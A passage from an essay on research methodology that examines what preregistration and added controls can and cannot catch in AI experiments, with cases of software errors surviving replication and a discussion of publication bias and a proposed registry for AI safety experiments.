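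Another of Liu's findings lacks a control that the registration could have included. The agent adopted the wrong answer less often, in 31.6% of trials, when it had already committed to its own answer. But the prompts in the two conditions differed in length and wording. Liu had to disclose this difference under the registration, which is useful to readers but does not separate the effect of timing from that of the prompt.

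An outside date and strict compliance with the plan are separate safeguards, and *What Does a Harness Repair?* lacked a different one in each of two studies. The team froze its third plan in its own repository, so that plan has no outside date. It registered its fourth plan on the Open Science Framework, which provided an outside date, but then made its first replication call before committing one set of hashes that the plan required. The paper therefore reports every result of the fourth study as descriptive.

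Readers can use a plan to identify a missing analysis only if the plan is public. The blog post *the preregistration halo* points out that many registrations remain private and others are abandoned.

### Errors that a registration preserves

Advance commitment limits what researchers can choose after seeing the results, but it does not correct errors in the software or the plan. For example, Bafna and colleagues registered predictions from a parser that dropped valid answers, and *HiPACE* registered a measure that depended on family size.

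*What Does a Harness Repair?* began with an automated search that seemed to have found a better way to run a small language model. The gain appeared again on new questions. An audit later showed that the gain came from questions on which the original setup had produced no readable answer, and that the software had been including the correct answers in the conversation. Repeating the test could not reveal the leaked answers because every repetition used the same software.

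The team then planted known defects in the pipeline, one at a time, to see how often replication would reproduce the false result. Replication reproduced it in 9 of the 20 cases the team could evaluate. A registered replication can therefore confirm an error, so researchers also need to read the inputs and compare the score with a trivial baseline.

Another example comes from Dong's project, where the models in one study audited the wrong program 384 times. The automated checks correctly confirmed that the code was identical in every condition, but it was the same wrong program each time. The AI agent noticed the mistake while reading a rating sheet, where it saw that a program returned the value its tests were supposed to reject.

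### How often controls overturn claims

The published cases cannot show how many AI findings fail when researchers add a proper control. Many of the registered studies from 2026 are preprints that no journal or conference has reviewed. In Dong's case, a language model reviewed the reports, and no human rated any of the data. More importantly, researchers choose whether to describe a failed claim, so the published cases may not be representative.

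Teams' choices about whether to publish their controls could bias the apparent failure rate in either direction. Suppose controls overturn 30 of 100 claims. If 50 of the 70 teams with surviving claims publish their controls, but only 5 of the other 30 do, the apparent failure rate will be 9%. If instead only 10 of the 70 teams report a control that changed nothing, while 15 of the 30 write a paper about their mistake, the rate will be 60%.

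There also appears to be no survey of how many AI studies researchers register. The closest is the 2021 search by van Miltenburg and colleagues, which found four papers that mentioned registration. Søgaard and colleagues noted in 2023 that workshops on registration at two major AI conferences had not yet led to publications or a visible change in practice. *What Does a Harness Repair?* names nine recent papers with registered or frozen designs, but these examples don't show how common such designs are.

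Medicine can answer such questions better because nearly all clinical trials are registered. Researchers can check whether each trial in a registry reported its results. Bastian argues that registration cannot provide this accountability in fields where it is rare.

*Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* considers a registry linked to a journal that would publish results regardless of outcome. It argues that a negative result from a badly run experiment is almost worthless, so each would need a competent reviewer. It also notes that some safety research is private or dangerous to publish, and that leaving it out could create obvious gaps that point others towards it. It concludes that the registry would probably not be worthwhile and suggests small grants for writing up negative results instead. Grants would get more failed experiments published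 but would not reveal the failure rate, because researchers would still choose which experiments to write up. A conference could estimate that rate by selecting accepted papers at random and paying independent teams to run a control on each.
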